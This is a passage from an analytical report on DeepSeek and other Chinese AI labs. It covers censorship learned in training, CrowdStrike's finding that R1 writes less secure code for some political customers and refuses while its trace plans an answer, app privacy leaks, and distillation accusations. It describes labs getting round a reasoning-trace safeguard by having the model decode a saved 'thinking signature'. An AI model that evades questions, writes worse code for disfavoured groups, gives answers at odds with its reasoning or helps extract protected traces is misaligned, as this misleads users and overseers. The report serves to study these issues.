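A refusal doesn't show who ordered it, or whether anyone did. An official may have demanded it, a nervous manager may have gone further than the rules require, or nobody may have chosen it, since a model can learn this behaviour from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 ordinary examples. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and to some questions on other sensitive subjects. A developer who trained on another model's answers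 could include 30 censored answers by accident.

Models from outside China also show political slant. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. The models differed by region and language, and the American ones differed significantly among themselves over progressive values.

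### Perplexity's retrained R1

If censorship is in the weights, more training should be able to remove it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried this in early 2025. It identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 to answer them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company didn't disclose where it got the new answers.

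*R1 1776*, Perplexity's public download page for its version of R1 without the political restrictions, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reports that removing the restrictions left the model's skill at mathematics and reasoning unchanged. Naseh and colleagues independently confirmed the removal. They gave the new model 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored, and it answered all of them.

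The answers from Perplexity's retrained model weren't always better than R1's. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the same prompts, and had two OpenAI models judge which version was more accurate. They chose the original in 58% and 62.5% of cases. For instance, the retrained model had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. R1 therefore contained a good deal of information that it normally withheld, and Perplexity's training seems to have added some errors.

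The removal was also fragile. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. It answered questions about Tiananmen Square in the normal 16-bit format, but in an 8-bit format, which takes half the memory, it again refused to answer them, as well as questions on nine other groups of sensitive topics. Perhaps the retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them to 8 bits undid the change.

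Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version but was serving customers the 8-bit one. It fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Testing downloaded weights can thus produce wrong results about a service that runs a compressed version of the model, even if the service has no filter.

Hobbyists also publish "abliterated" models, which they have altered to stop refusals. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports that this leaves the bias about Taiwan in place, including the difference between Simplified and Traditional characters. Refusals and bias therefore appear to need separate remedies.

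### Sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that political training might affect work unrelated to politics. Its researchers ran R1's raw weights, so a filter outside the model could not have affected the results. They set 50 programming tasks and varied a short description of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 descriptions and made five attempts at each combination, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge rated the code for security flaws, and was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person had also rated.

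When the prompt didn't describe the customer, 19% of R1's programs had serious flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this rise of about 8 percentage points an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate.

That example is weak evidence by itself. Each description got 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than the starting rate would predict. Among 121 descriptions, one or two might show a rise that large by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. That would be stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike didn't publish the results for each description.

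The refusals are much harder to attribute to chance. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning trace sometimes included a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical task and a detailed plan, but the reply was only that it couldn't help. Qiu and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between trace and answer through DeepSeek's API, where a filter might have caused it. CrowdStrike's test shows that the weights alone can produce such a mismatch.

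CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, an accidental effect in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and this may have affected the code it writes.

Programmers rarely mention Tibet when they ask for code, and any unusual detail might also make a model's code less secure, even without political training. CrowdStrike's list of places and groups contains no obscure but uncontroversial ones that would test this. Another test would be to give the same tasks to Perplexity's retrained R1. If its code were equally secure for every customer, R1's political training would be the most likely cause of the difference.

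## Inspecting the app: the exposed database and where user data goes

CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself, so its prompts never reached DeepSeek. Most people use DeepSeek's app or website, and the company receives everything they type. According to its privacy policy, it stores data on servers in China. Outsiders can't look inside those servers, but they can check whether any are exposed to the internet, and they can examine the app's code and record what the app sends. Regulators can also order the company to answer questions.

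### The open database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems from outside. They first mapped its public internet addresses and found about 30 subdomains (addresses ending in deepseek.com). Most of these, including the chatbot and technical documentation pages, appeared harmless.

Programs on a server accept connections through numbered ports, and websites normally use ports 80 and 443. The researchers tried other ports and found 8123 and 9000 open on two of the subdomains. These led to a database that had no password. It ran on ClickHouse, free software that companies often use to store logs. Anyone who added "/play" to the address could open a web page and type commands to the database.

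The command SHOW TABLES listed the database's tables. One of them, log_stream, held more than a million log entries, starting on January 6, 2025. The entries contained chat text, API keys (secret codes that programs use to identify themselves) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A million entries could come from far fewer chats, because a server often writes several log lines for one request. Wiz did not say how many people were affected.

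The researchers say they ran no intrusive commands beyond listing what was there, to keep within ethical limits. They found that the chat logs were open, and they saw some users' prompts, which were in Chinese, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. They also warned that another command might have copied passwords and files from the server itself, depending on DeepSeek's settings, but they didn't test this.

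Wiz's researchers weren't sure how to reach DeepSeek, which reportedly had no public relations staff, so they wrote to every company email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek quickly closed the database. Silicon UK reports that this happened within half an hour. Wiz's co-founder, Ami Luttwak, put it at less than an hour in a Reuters story by Satter, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* says "within hours".

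The most important unknown is whether anyone else copied the data first. Luttwak said his firm believed others had found the database too, because it was so easy to find. That is a reasonable guess, but he offered no evidence that anyone had. DeepSeek's access records might settle the matter, but the company didn't respond to questions from Reuters or CyberScoop. The oldest log entry suggests the database was open for up to about three weeks, but the period could be shorter if DeepSeek exposed the database after it began collecting logs, or longer if it deleted older entries.

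The database is now closed, so nobody can repeat the discovery, and the people who made it profit from fear of such mistakes. Still, their account gives specific addresses, ports and commands, and DeepSeek's quick fix supports it.

### Reading the phone app

Phone apps are distributed as machine code, which is hard for people to read. Researchers use software to translate the code into a more readable form, then search it for internet addresses, encryption keys and function names. Next, they run the app with a tool that records each call to chosen functions, along with their inputs and outputs. Because they control the phone, they can often see data before the app encrypts it. They also record the app's network traffic to see where each message goes and whether it is readable in transit.

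NowSecure (2025), which tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the app was then the most downloaded free app on Google Play and third on Apple's store. Apple's system normally stops apps from sending unencrypted data, but DeepSeek had switched this protection off. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration data unencrypted, including the phone's language and operating system. Anyone with access to the network could have read or changed this data.

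NowSecure also found that the app encrypted some data with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app. Anyone who extracted the key could decrypt that data. The researchers traced the encryption function and saw it handling a user ID that the app had generated. They also recovered a username and password from a temporary file, although a thief would generally need the unlocked phone to do the same.

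The company warns in its summary that prompts were at risk, but its examples of unencrypted traffic contain only device and registration data. The addresses it lists for chat requests all begin with "https", so the app encrypted those requests in transit. The faults were real and easy to avoid, but they don't show that strangers could read users' chats over the network.

Others found similar faults. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) reports that the university's IT department confirmed the missing transport encryption. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, examined the Android version and found weak encryption and keys written into the code, but no "overtly malicious behavior". It also found code that hinders outside analysis of the app, though a company may use such code simply to deter hackers and copycats.

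### Traffic to ByteDance and the China Mobile code

The iPhone app also sent device and performance data to Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business. NowSecure looked up one of the receiving addresses and found that it was in the United States and registered to an American telecoms company. A server's location is therefore weak evidence of who can read its data. Traffic to Volcengine also doesn't prove that ByteDance uses the data for its own purposes, since Volcengine sells services to other companies, as Amazon's cloud business does.

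Feroot Security, a Canadian company, deciphered deliberately obscured code on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to the identity-checking systems of China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that regulators have barred from operating in the United States. The Associated Press asked two academics to check, and both confirmed the links, as Tau (2025) reports in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*.

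Nobody saw data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America. One of the academics, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, concluded that the code was probably active only for some users or some ways of logging in. An innocent explanation could be that China Mobile confirms the phone numbers of its own customers, but neither company replied to the AP. Feroot's chief executive found it hard to believe that the link was accidental. It was probably deliberate, but it could have been built for logins rather than spying. China Mobile later invested in DeepSeek, which gives the companies a commercial tie but is not evidence of what happens to users' data.

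*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the website. In May 2026, working from the eastern United States, the researchers tested 42 chatbots. They created accounts, asked each general chatbot about the weather and then for a dentist in a named neighbourhood, and recorded every request the browser sent. In a second round, they used a modified browser that logs which script reads which part of a page.

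DeepSeek's site gives each chat a short title summarising the user's question. A Volcengine script read this title from the page and sent it to ByteDance. ByteDance also received the user's email address, or a scrambled version of it, and an identifier that would let it match the address to the chat. Bekos and colleagues think that such leaks are mostly inadvertent. Analytics scripts collect page titles from all kinds of websites, and a shop's page title might reveal only a product name, such as "Men's Running Shoes".

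In April, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026) had typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and found that DeepSeek's site gave outside companies only a code identifying the chat. A test with a single prompt can miss a chat title that appears late, but in the May test DeepSeek's site sent the title out as soon as the user submitted a prompt. DeepSeek may have changed its site between the two tests, or the title may have appeared more slowly in April.

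All these methods can trace data only to the first server it reaches, so they can't show whether a company then passes prompts to somebody else, as Moonshot allegedly did with Claude.

### Italy, South Korea and Germany

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), the Garante then found that the app was gone from the stores, but the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still use the service. On January 30 the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data and opened an investigation.

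The ban was still in force in January 2026. DeepSeek did not appoint a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires, until late May 2025. The Garante established that DeepSeek was serving Italians and appeared to be breaking several of the law's requirements. Because the company disputed that the law applied, its exchange with the Garante revealed little about what happened to the data.

Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek admitted to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and accepted the commission's proposal to suspend the app. The app left Korean app stores on February 15, but people who already had it could keep using it.

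The commission published its findings on April 24. In the month before the suspension, DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data sent to Volcengine included the text of users' prompts, which the iPhone teardown had not shown.

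DeepSeek replied that Volcengine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve the service and its security. The commission answered that these improvements didn't require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the commission also told DeepSeek to delete the data it had already exported and to appoint a representative in Korea.

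DeepSeek accepted part of this, published a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads in Korea on April 28 (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). By November the commission was presenting the case in a competition for good public administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. Italy's ban was still in force after a year.

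In a US test in May 2026, chat titles reached ByteDance. A title can reveal what a person asked about, so ending the transfer of prompts left a similar privacy problem unsolved, at least for American users. The result doesn't prove that DeepSeek broke its promise in Korea, because the test wasn't done there and a title is not the whole prompt.

Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek cooperated more in Korea partly because the commission had a record of tough enforcement. European regulators had less leverage over a company that was willing to do without their markets.

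In June 2025, the Berlin data protection authority sent notices to Apple and Google, which run the app stores, under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a procedure for reporting illegal content. The store then decides whether to remove the app, so a notice is not itself a ban. Christakis and Raj see both promise and risk in this approach.

Part of the legal case that some European authorities made about data going to China depends on a disputed reading of the GDPR. The GDPR has strict rules for transfers, in which one organisation sends personal data to another outside the EU. A person in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek's app gives the data directly to a Chinese company, which may not count as a transfer. If it doesn't, a regulator can still argue that DeepSeek fails to keep the data secure, but would need different evidence.

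### Comparable failures at American companies

Leaving data open online is a common mistake. The Stack points out that in 2023 the same security firm that found DeepSeek's database discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers. That was far more data than DeepSeek's million log lines, but DeepSeek's leak was worse in one respect, because it exposed what members of the public had typed in private. The Microsoft case shows that carelessness is enough to explain the open database, especially at a young company whose user numbers had just soared.

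American chatbots also send data about their users to outside companies. Bekos and colleagues recorded these flows in May 2026:

| Chatbot | Data sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chat titles and email address | ByteDance |
| Kimi | Chat titles, full prompts and email address | Google |
| ChatGPT | Chat titles | Meta |
| ChatGPT | Email address | Google |
| Grok | Chat titles | Google |

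In this test, a Chinese lab's site sent full prompts to an American advertising company. ChatGPT sent chat titles to one company and email addresses to another, which makes it harder for either to connect a chat with a person. OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, have since removed the trackers. Moonshot forwarded the researchers' warning about Kimi to the appropriate team. The researchers don't list DeepSeek among the companies that responded. In the April test, Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude's site sent the user's name, email address and a keyword from the prompt to Intercom, a customer-support service, while DeepSeek's site shared none of these.

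Regulators have pursued American companies too. Italy's Garante banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over faults similar to DeepSeek's, and the two cases differ mainly in how the companies responded. OpenAI cooperated, and the Garante lifted the ban within weeks. It still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. The Korean commission had inspected six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the year before it turned to DeepSeek, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

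### Chinese state access to stored data

Being subject to Chinese law does set DeepSeek apart. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. If an agency asked DeepSeek for a user's chats, the company would find it hard to refuse and might not be allowed to tell anyone. The law is a reason to expect that the state could obtain the data, but it isn't evidence that the state has done so, and none of the investigations described here found that it had.

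App tests are unlikely to show whether DeepSeek gives users' chats to Chinese authorities, because it could hand over stored chats inside China without changing anything visible on the user's phone. An outsider would need a leaked order, a witness from the company or intelligence from a government. The exposed database can't settle the question either, because the people who found it did not examine who inside China had used it.

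After the Korean findings, China's Foreign Ministry said the government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Foreign governments worry most about agencies demanding data in ways Chinese law allows, which the denial does not cover.

The United States, Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and several European countries restricted DeepSeek on some or all government devices, as Christakis and Raj describe. The governments acted as a precaution, without waiting for proof, because of what the Chinese state could do. That possibility may be reason enough for an official with access to secrets to avoid the app, but someone asking for a recipe might weigh it differently.

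A German who uses ChatGPT can ask a similar question about American agencies, which also have legal powers to obtain data from companies. American companies can challenge some demands in court, and many publish counts of the requests they receive. These safeguards are incomplete, particularly for foreigners, but the counts give outsiders some idea of how often the government requests data.

The risk to stored data comes from using DeepSeek's service, not from the model. For organisations that wanted to use the model, NowSecure recommended running the published weights on their own machines or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. If they run it themselves, no outside company receives the prompts, but if they use a hosted copy, they have to trust the host instead of DeepSeek.

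## Judging accusations of distillation

Anthropic says some prompts sent to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's servers turned up at its model, Claude. In September 2026 it accused both labs of passing customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and saving those answers as training material. American companies and officials have made many other accusations of distillation since DeepSeek released R1.

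An accusation of distillation can include up to three claims: that a lab queried a rival's model against the rival's terms, that it trained its own model on the answers, and that much of its model's ability comes from those answers. A lab could query Claude, for example, without training on the answers, or train on them and gain little.

An accusation of breaching terms of service requires the least proof. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so an engineer at a Chinese lab breaks the rules even by using it to fix a bug. Some of the alleged use was ordinary work like this. According to a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development.

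### What account logs can show

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that resell access to Claude through large numbers of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' prompts with those of unrelated customers. A single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

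Anthropic then tried to work out who was behind the accounts, using internet addresses, metadata attached to the requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, the MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

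| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 20.5% |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% |

News reports usually led with the total of 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three labs, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the labs of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic alleged only that they had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

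Anthropic published no logs to support its claims, so they remain assertions. The links to individual employees would be strong evidence if an independent auditor confirmed them. The count for each lab is less reliable because labs share resellers. Anthropic later found that some accounts it had tied to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Logs are weaker evidence of training, since Anthropic can't see what a rival does with Claude's answers, but the content of the prompts provides some evidence. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Ordinary customers seldom want that, but a lab could use it to make reasoning examples. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which is useful for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives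 to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If DeepSeek trained on these, Claude's output helped teach its models to evade political questions.

Labs sometimes used Claude to help with the training as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If Anthropic's logs contain that code, they are much better evidence of training than a large number of prompts.

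### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were. If each had 2,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the answer, DeepSeek's share would be:

150,000 × 2,000 = 300 million tokens

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the exchanges amount to about 0.002% of that. Even if they were ten times as long, they would be only 0.02%. A model could not get its general knowledge of the world from so little text.

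The number looks much larger beside the roughly 800,000 examples that turned V3 into R1, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly a fifth as many. Measured by amount of text, the proportion is probably smaller, at about 5%, because Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the R1 set implies an average of 8,000 tokens per example. That much text could still change a model's behaviour noticeably, given that 30 censored answers were enough to make one model evasive about Taiwan.

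These comparisons show only scale. Anthropic gives no dates for DeepSeek's exchanges, which may have happened long after the company trained V3 and R1.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for output in the spring of 2026, the 300 million tokens would cost $7,500, and all 16 million exchanges in the February accusation would cost roughly $800,000. The data would therefore have cost little compared with the training run, unless DeepSeek bought far more than Anthropic saw. DeepSeek could have saved much more by skipping the research that produced such good answers, but nobody has published an estimate.

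### When a model calls itself Claude

Outsiders can't search Anthropic's logs, but they can question the Chinese models. A model that introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT may have been distilled from that chatbot, or it may have picked up the name from ordinary web pages. People have posted enormous numbers of chatbot answers online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many of those answers name the chatbot. A model trained on web pages can learn from them that an AI assistant usually replies "ChatGPT" when asked its name.

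A Kimi user who gets the reply "I am Claude" may actually have reached Claude, if Moonshot was forwarding requests to it. A tester can rule this out by running Kimi's weights on their own machine. If a model doesn't call itself Claude, that is only weak evidence against distillation, because a lab that trained on Claude's answers could easily have deleted the name from them first.

Similar style is weaker evidence still. Testers can train a program to recognise a model's typical words, sentence patterns and layout, and then see which other models' text it mistakes for that model's. But labs train on much of the same web text and aim for the same kind of helpful answer, so their models would resemble one another somewhat without any copying. A lab may also train on a public dataset that somebody else generated with an American model, and its own model would then pick up the style even if the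 lab never used the American model itself.

Odd mistakes are better evidence of distillation than general style. Suppose testers choose 20 strange habits of Claude's, each of which turns up in only 5% of unrelated models. If the habits were independent, about one unrelated model in 90 million would share ten or more of them. But web pages that quote Claude carry many of its habits together, so one batch of scraped text could produce all ten. The testers would therefore need to compare the suspect with models whose makers had no access to Claude but used similar web text for training. Habits that Claude acquired only recently would be stronger evidence, because few examples would have had time to reach the web.

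Fingerprinting a model's weights can help show that it shares an origin with another model, but it doesn't test for distillation. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so DePue could detect that both were trained from the same starting values. Copying a model's files and training them further may leave similar traces. Distillation transfers text, so the new model's weights need not resemble the old one's. Outsiders also can't compare a model's weights with those of Claude or GPT-5, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep them secret.

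Even a perfect behavioural fingerprint would show only that Claude's answers were in the training data. They could have come from fake accounts, a reseller's archive, a public dataset or an ordinary web page, and the fingerprint wouldn't measure what the model gained from them.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and R1

In January 2025, within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected was by DeepSeek, but it published none of that evidence. In February 2026 it gave a US House committee a fuller account. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their outputs. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained the same month about a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests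 to its Gemini model.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees reviewing their R1 paper for *Nature* that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model, V3, had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no examples from OpenAI, but he thought it probably hadn't needed them, because other labs had tried its method and got good results.

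R1-Zero, the forerunner that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, supports that view. It learned to reach correct answers by trial and error, so its training didn't require another model's reasoning. OpenAI was also hiding its models' raw reasoning traces at the time, which made them hard to copy. But DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, not other training data or other companies' models, and the referees couldn't search the training set.

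The US agencies repeated the accusation on September 8, 2026, with a list of the models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. V3 and R1 had both come out by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but in that case "mid-2025" is wrong.

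The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which DeepSeek could have used in time, so the mistake doesn't clear the company. But it is a reason to be careful with the rest of the advisory, whose company-level detail The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls "unusually specific". The list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away, so anyone can collect its answers without an OpenAI account.

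### Alibaba and the growing totals

Anthropic next accused Alibaba of distillation in a June 2026 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It sent the letter ahead of a hearing on AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 fake accounts. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, dates the campaign from April 22 to June 5.

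The figures were much higher when Anthropic published its threat report on September 10. It had found campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February and gave totals for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
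| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges must have taken place in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have found older traffic that it had missed in June. It doesn't explain the difference between the figures.

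If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, equivalent to 2% of V3's pre-training text. DeepSeek averaged more exchanges per day in July than there were examples in R1's fine-tuning set. The objection that DeepSeek's February figure was too small to matter therefore doesn't apply to these figures.

But an exchange isn't always a new training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected, so one trace could be counted more than once. Software working through a long programming task may also call Claude dozens of times and resend much of the same text each time.

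Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, then converted the results into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. To know that the results were used to train these models, Anthropic would need more than traffic counts, such as file names or code that Alibaba's engineers had shown to Claude, but it doesn't say what evidence it has.

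### Claude's answers under other labels

Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of serving Claude's answers to their own customers, which is less like the usual picture of distillation, in which a lab writes the prompts itself. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period through 5,380 fake accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly chose which requests to forward by looking for signs that the customer was using certain outside coding tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code.

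Such a scheme would help the lab by giving its customers better answers and by giving it a stock of real tasks with Claude's solutions attached. Xiaomi is accused only of collecting the solutions. Anthropic found that Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude, but did not find that it showed users Claude's answers.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also got round a safeguard to collect Claude's reasoning. Claude sends the customer a code, called a thinking signature, in place of its raw reasoning trace, and Anthropic's servers can use the code to look up the trace when the conversation continues. Anthropic says the labs saved the code, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn the code back into the full trace.

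The examples suggest how much Anthropic could read. A Kimi user, whom Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. A request sent to DeepSeek contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Both users presumably thought they were dealing with a Chinese company, but an American one ended up with their data. Regulators who ask where a chatbot sends prompts would have as much reason to care about this as about traffic to ByteDance.

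If the charge is true, anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the company's own service during those weeks may have measured Claude some of the time. DeepSeek allegedly selected users of coding tools, so this is more likely to have affected programming tests than a simple question about Tiananmen Square. Researchers who ran the published weights themselves avoided the problem.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

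Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been making accusations since the spring. In a memo of April 23, 2026, he described industrial-scale campaigns that let foreign companies release models appearing to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a cable, the State Department then told diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reports that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

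In July, the week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company on X of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model Anthropic sold to the general public. Around the same time, he also accused Moonshot of using banned chips.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian. Xian wrote that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". Other AI specialists called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and said officials had given no justification for it.

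Xian's dates are good evidence against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because pre-training a model of that size takes months. They don't rule out a smaller role for those answers, since a lab can add new examples near the end of post-training. The last stage of reinforcement learning for R1, for instance, took about 80 hours. The dates also have no bearing on older versions of Claude, which Moonshot had allegedly been using since at least mid-2025.

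The agencies backed Kratsios in their September 8 advisory, stating that Moonshot had taken "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Two days later, Anthropic published a long account of Moonshot's conduct that didn't mention Fable. It said that Moonshot had sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Claude Opus, an older line of models. Anthropic also said that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It described only one lab, Zhipu, as targeting Fable, and Zhipu gave up the attempt.

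Anthropic runs Fable and has strong reason to report any theft of its best model's answers, but it has reported none. This makes the claim about Fable considerably weaker than the broader claim that Moonshot used Claude. The agencies may still have had information from another source, such as a cloud company that also sells access to Claude.

### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI described a distillation campaign against its own models. Johnson (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI saw a little suspicious activity on July 1 and much more on July 24 and 25, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 similar prompts. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it says it stopped the operation.

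The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the users did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. Their method closely resembles the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and outside researchers had reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. So there is good reason to believe the method works, whoever used it.

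OpenAI's evidence about who was responsible is weaker. It attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it wasn't clear whether all of the activity was related. It gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". News coverage left out much of this caution. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) said that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of "wide-scale distillation" to improve its own models, although OpenAI had called the activity "consistent with" distillation.

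The scale was also modest. The users sent about four prompts each on the two busiest days, which would total 32 million tokens at 2,000 tokens a prompt. Most of the activity came after K3's launch in mid-July, so it can't have contributed to the model Kratsios was complaining about. Moonshot could have used the results for K3.1 Pro, which it released in October.

### Replies from Beijing and from critics

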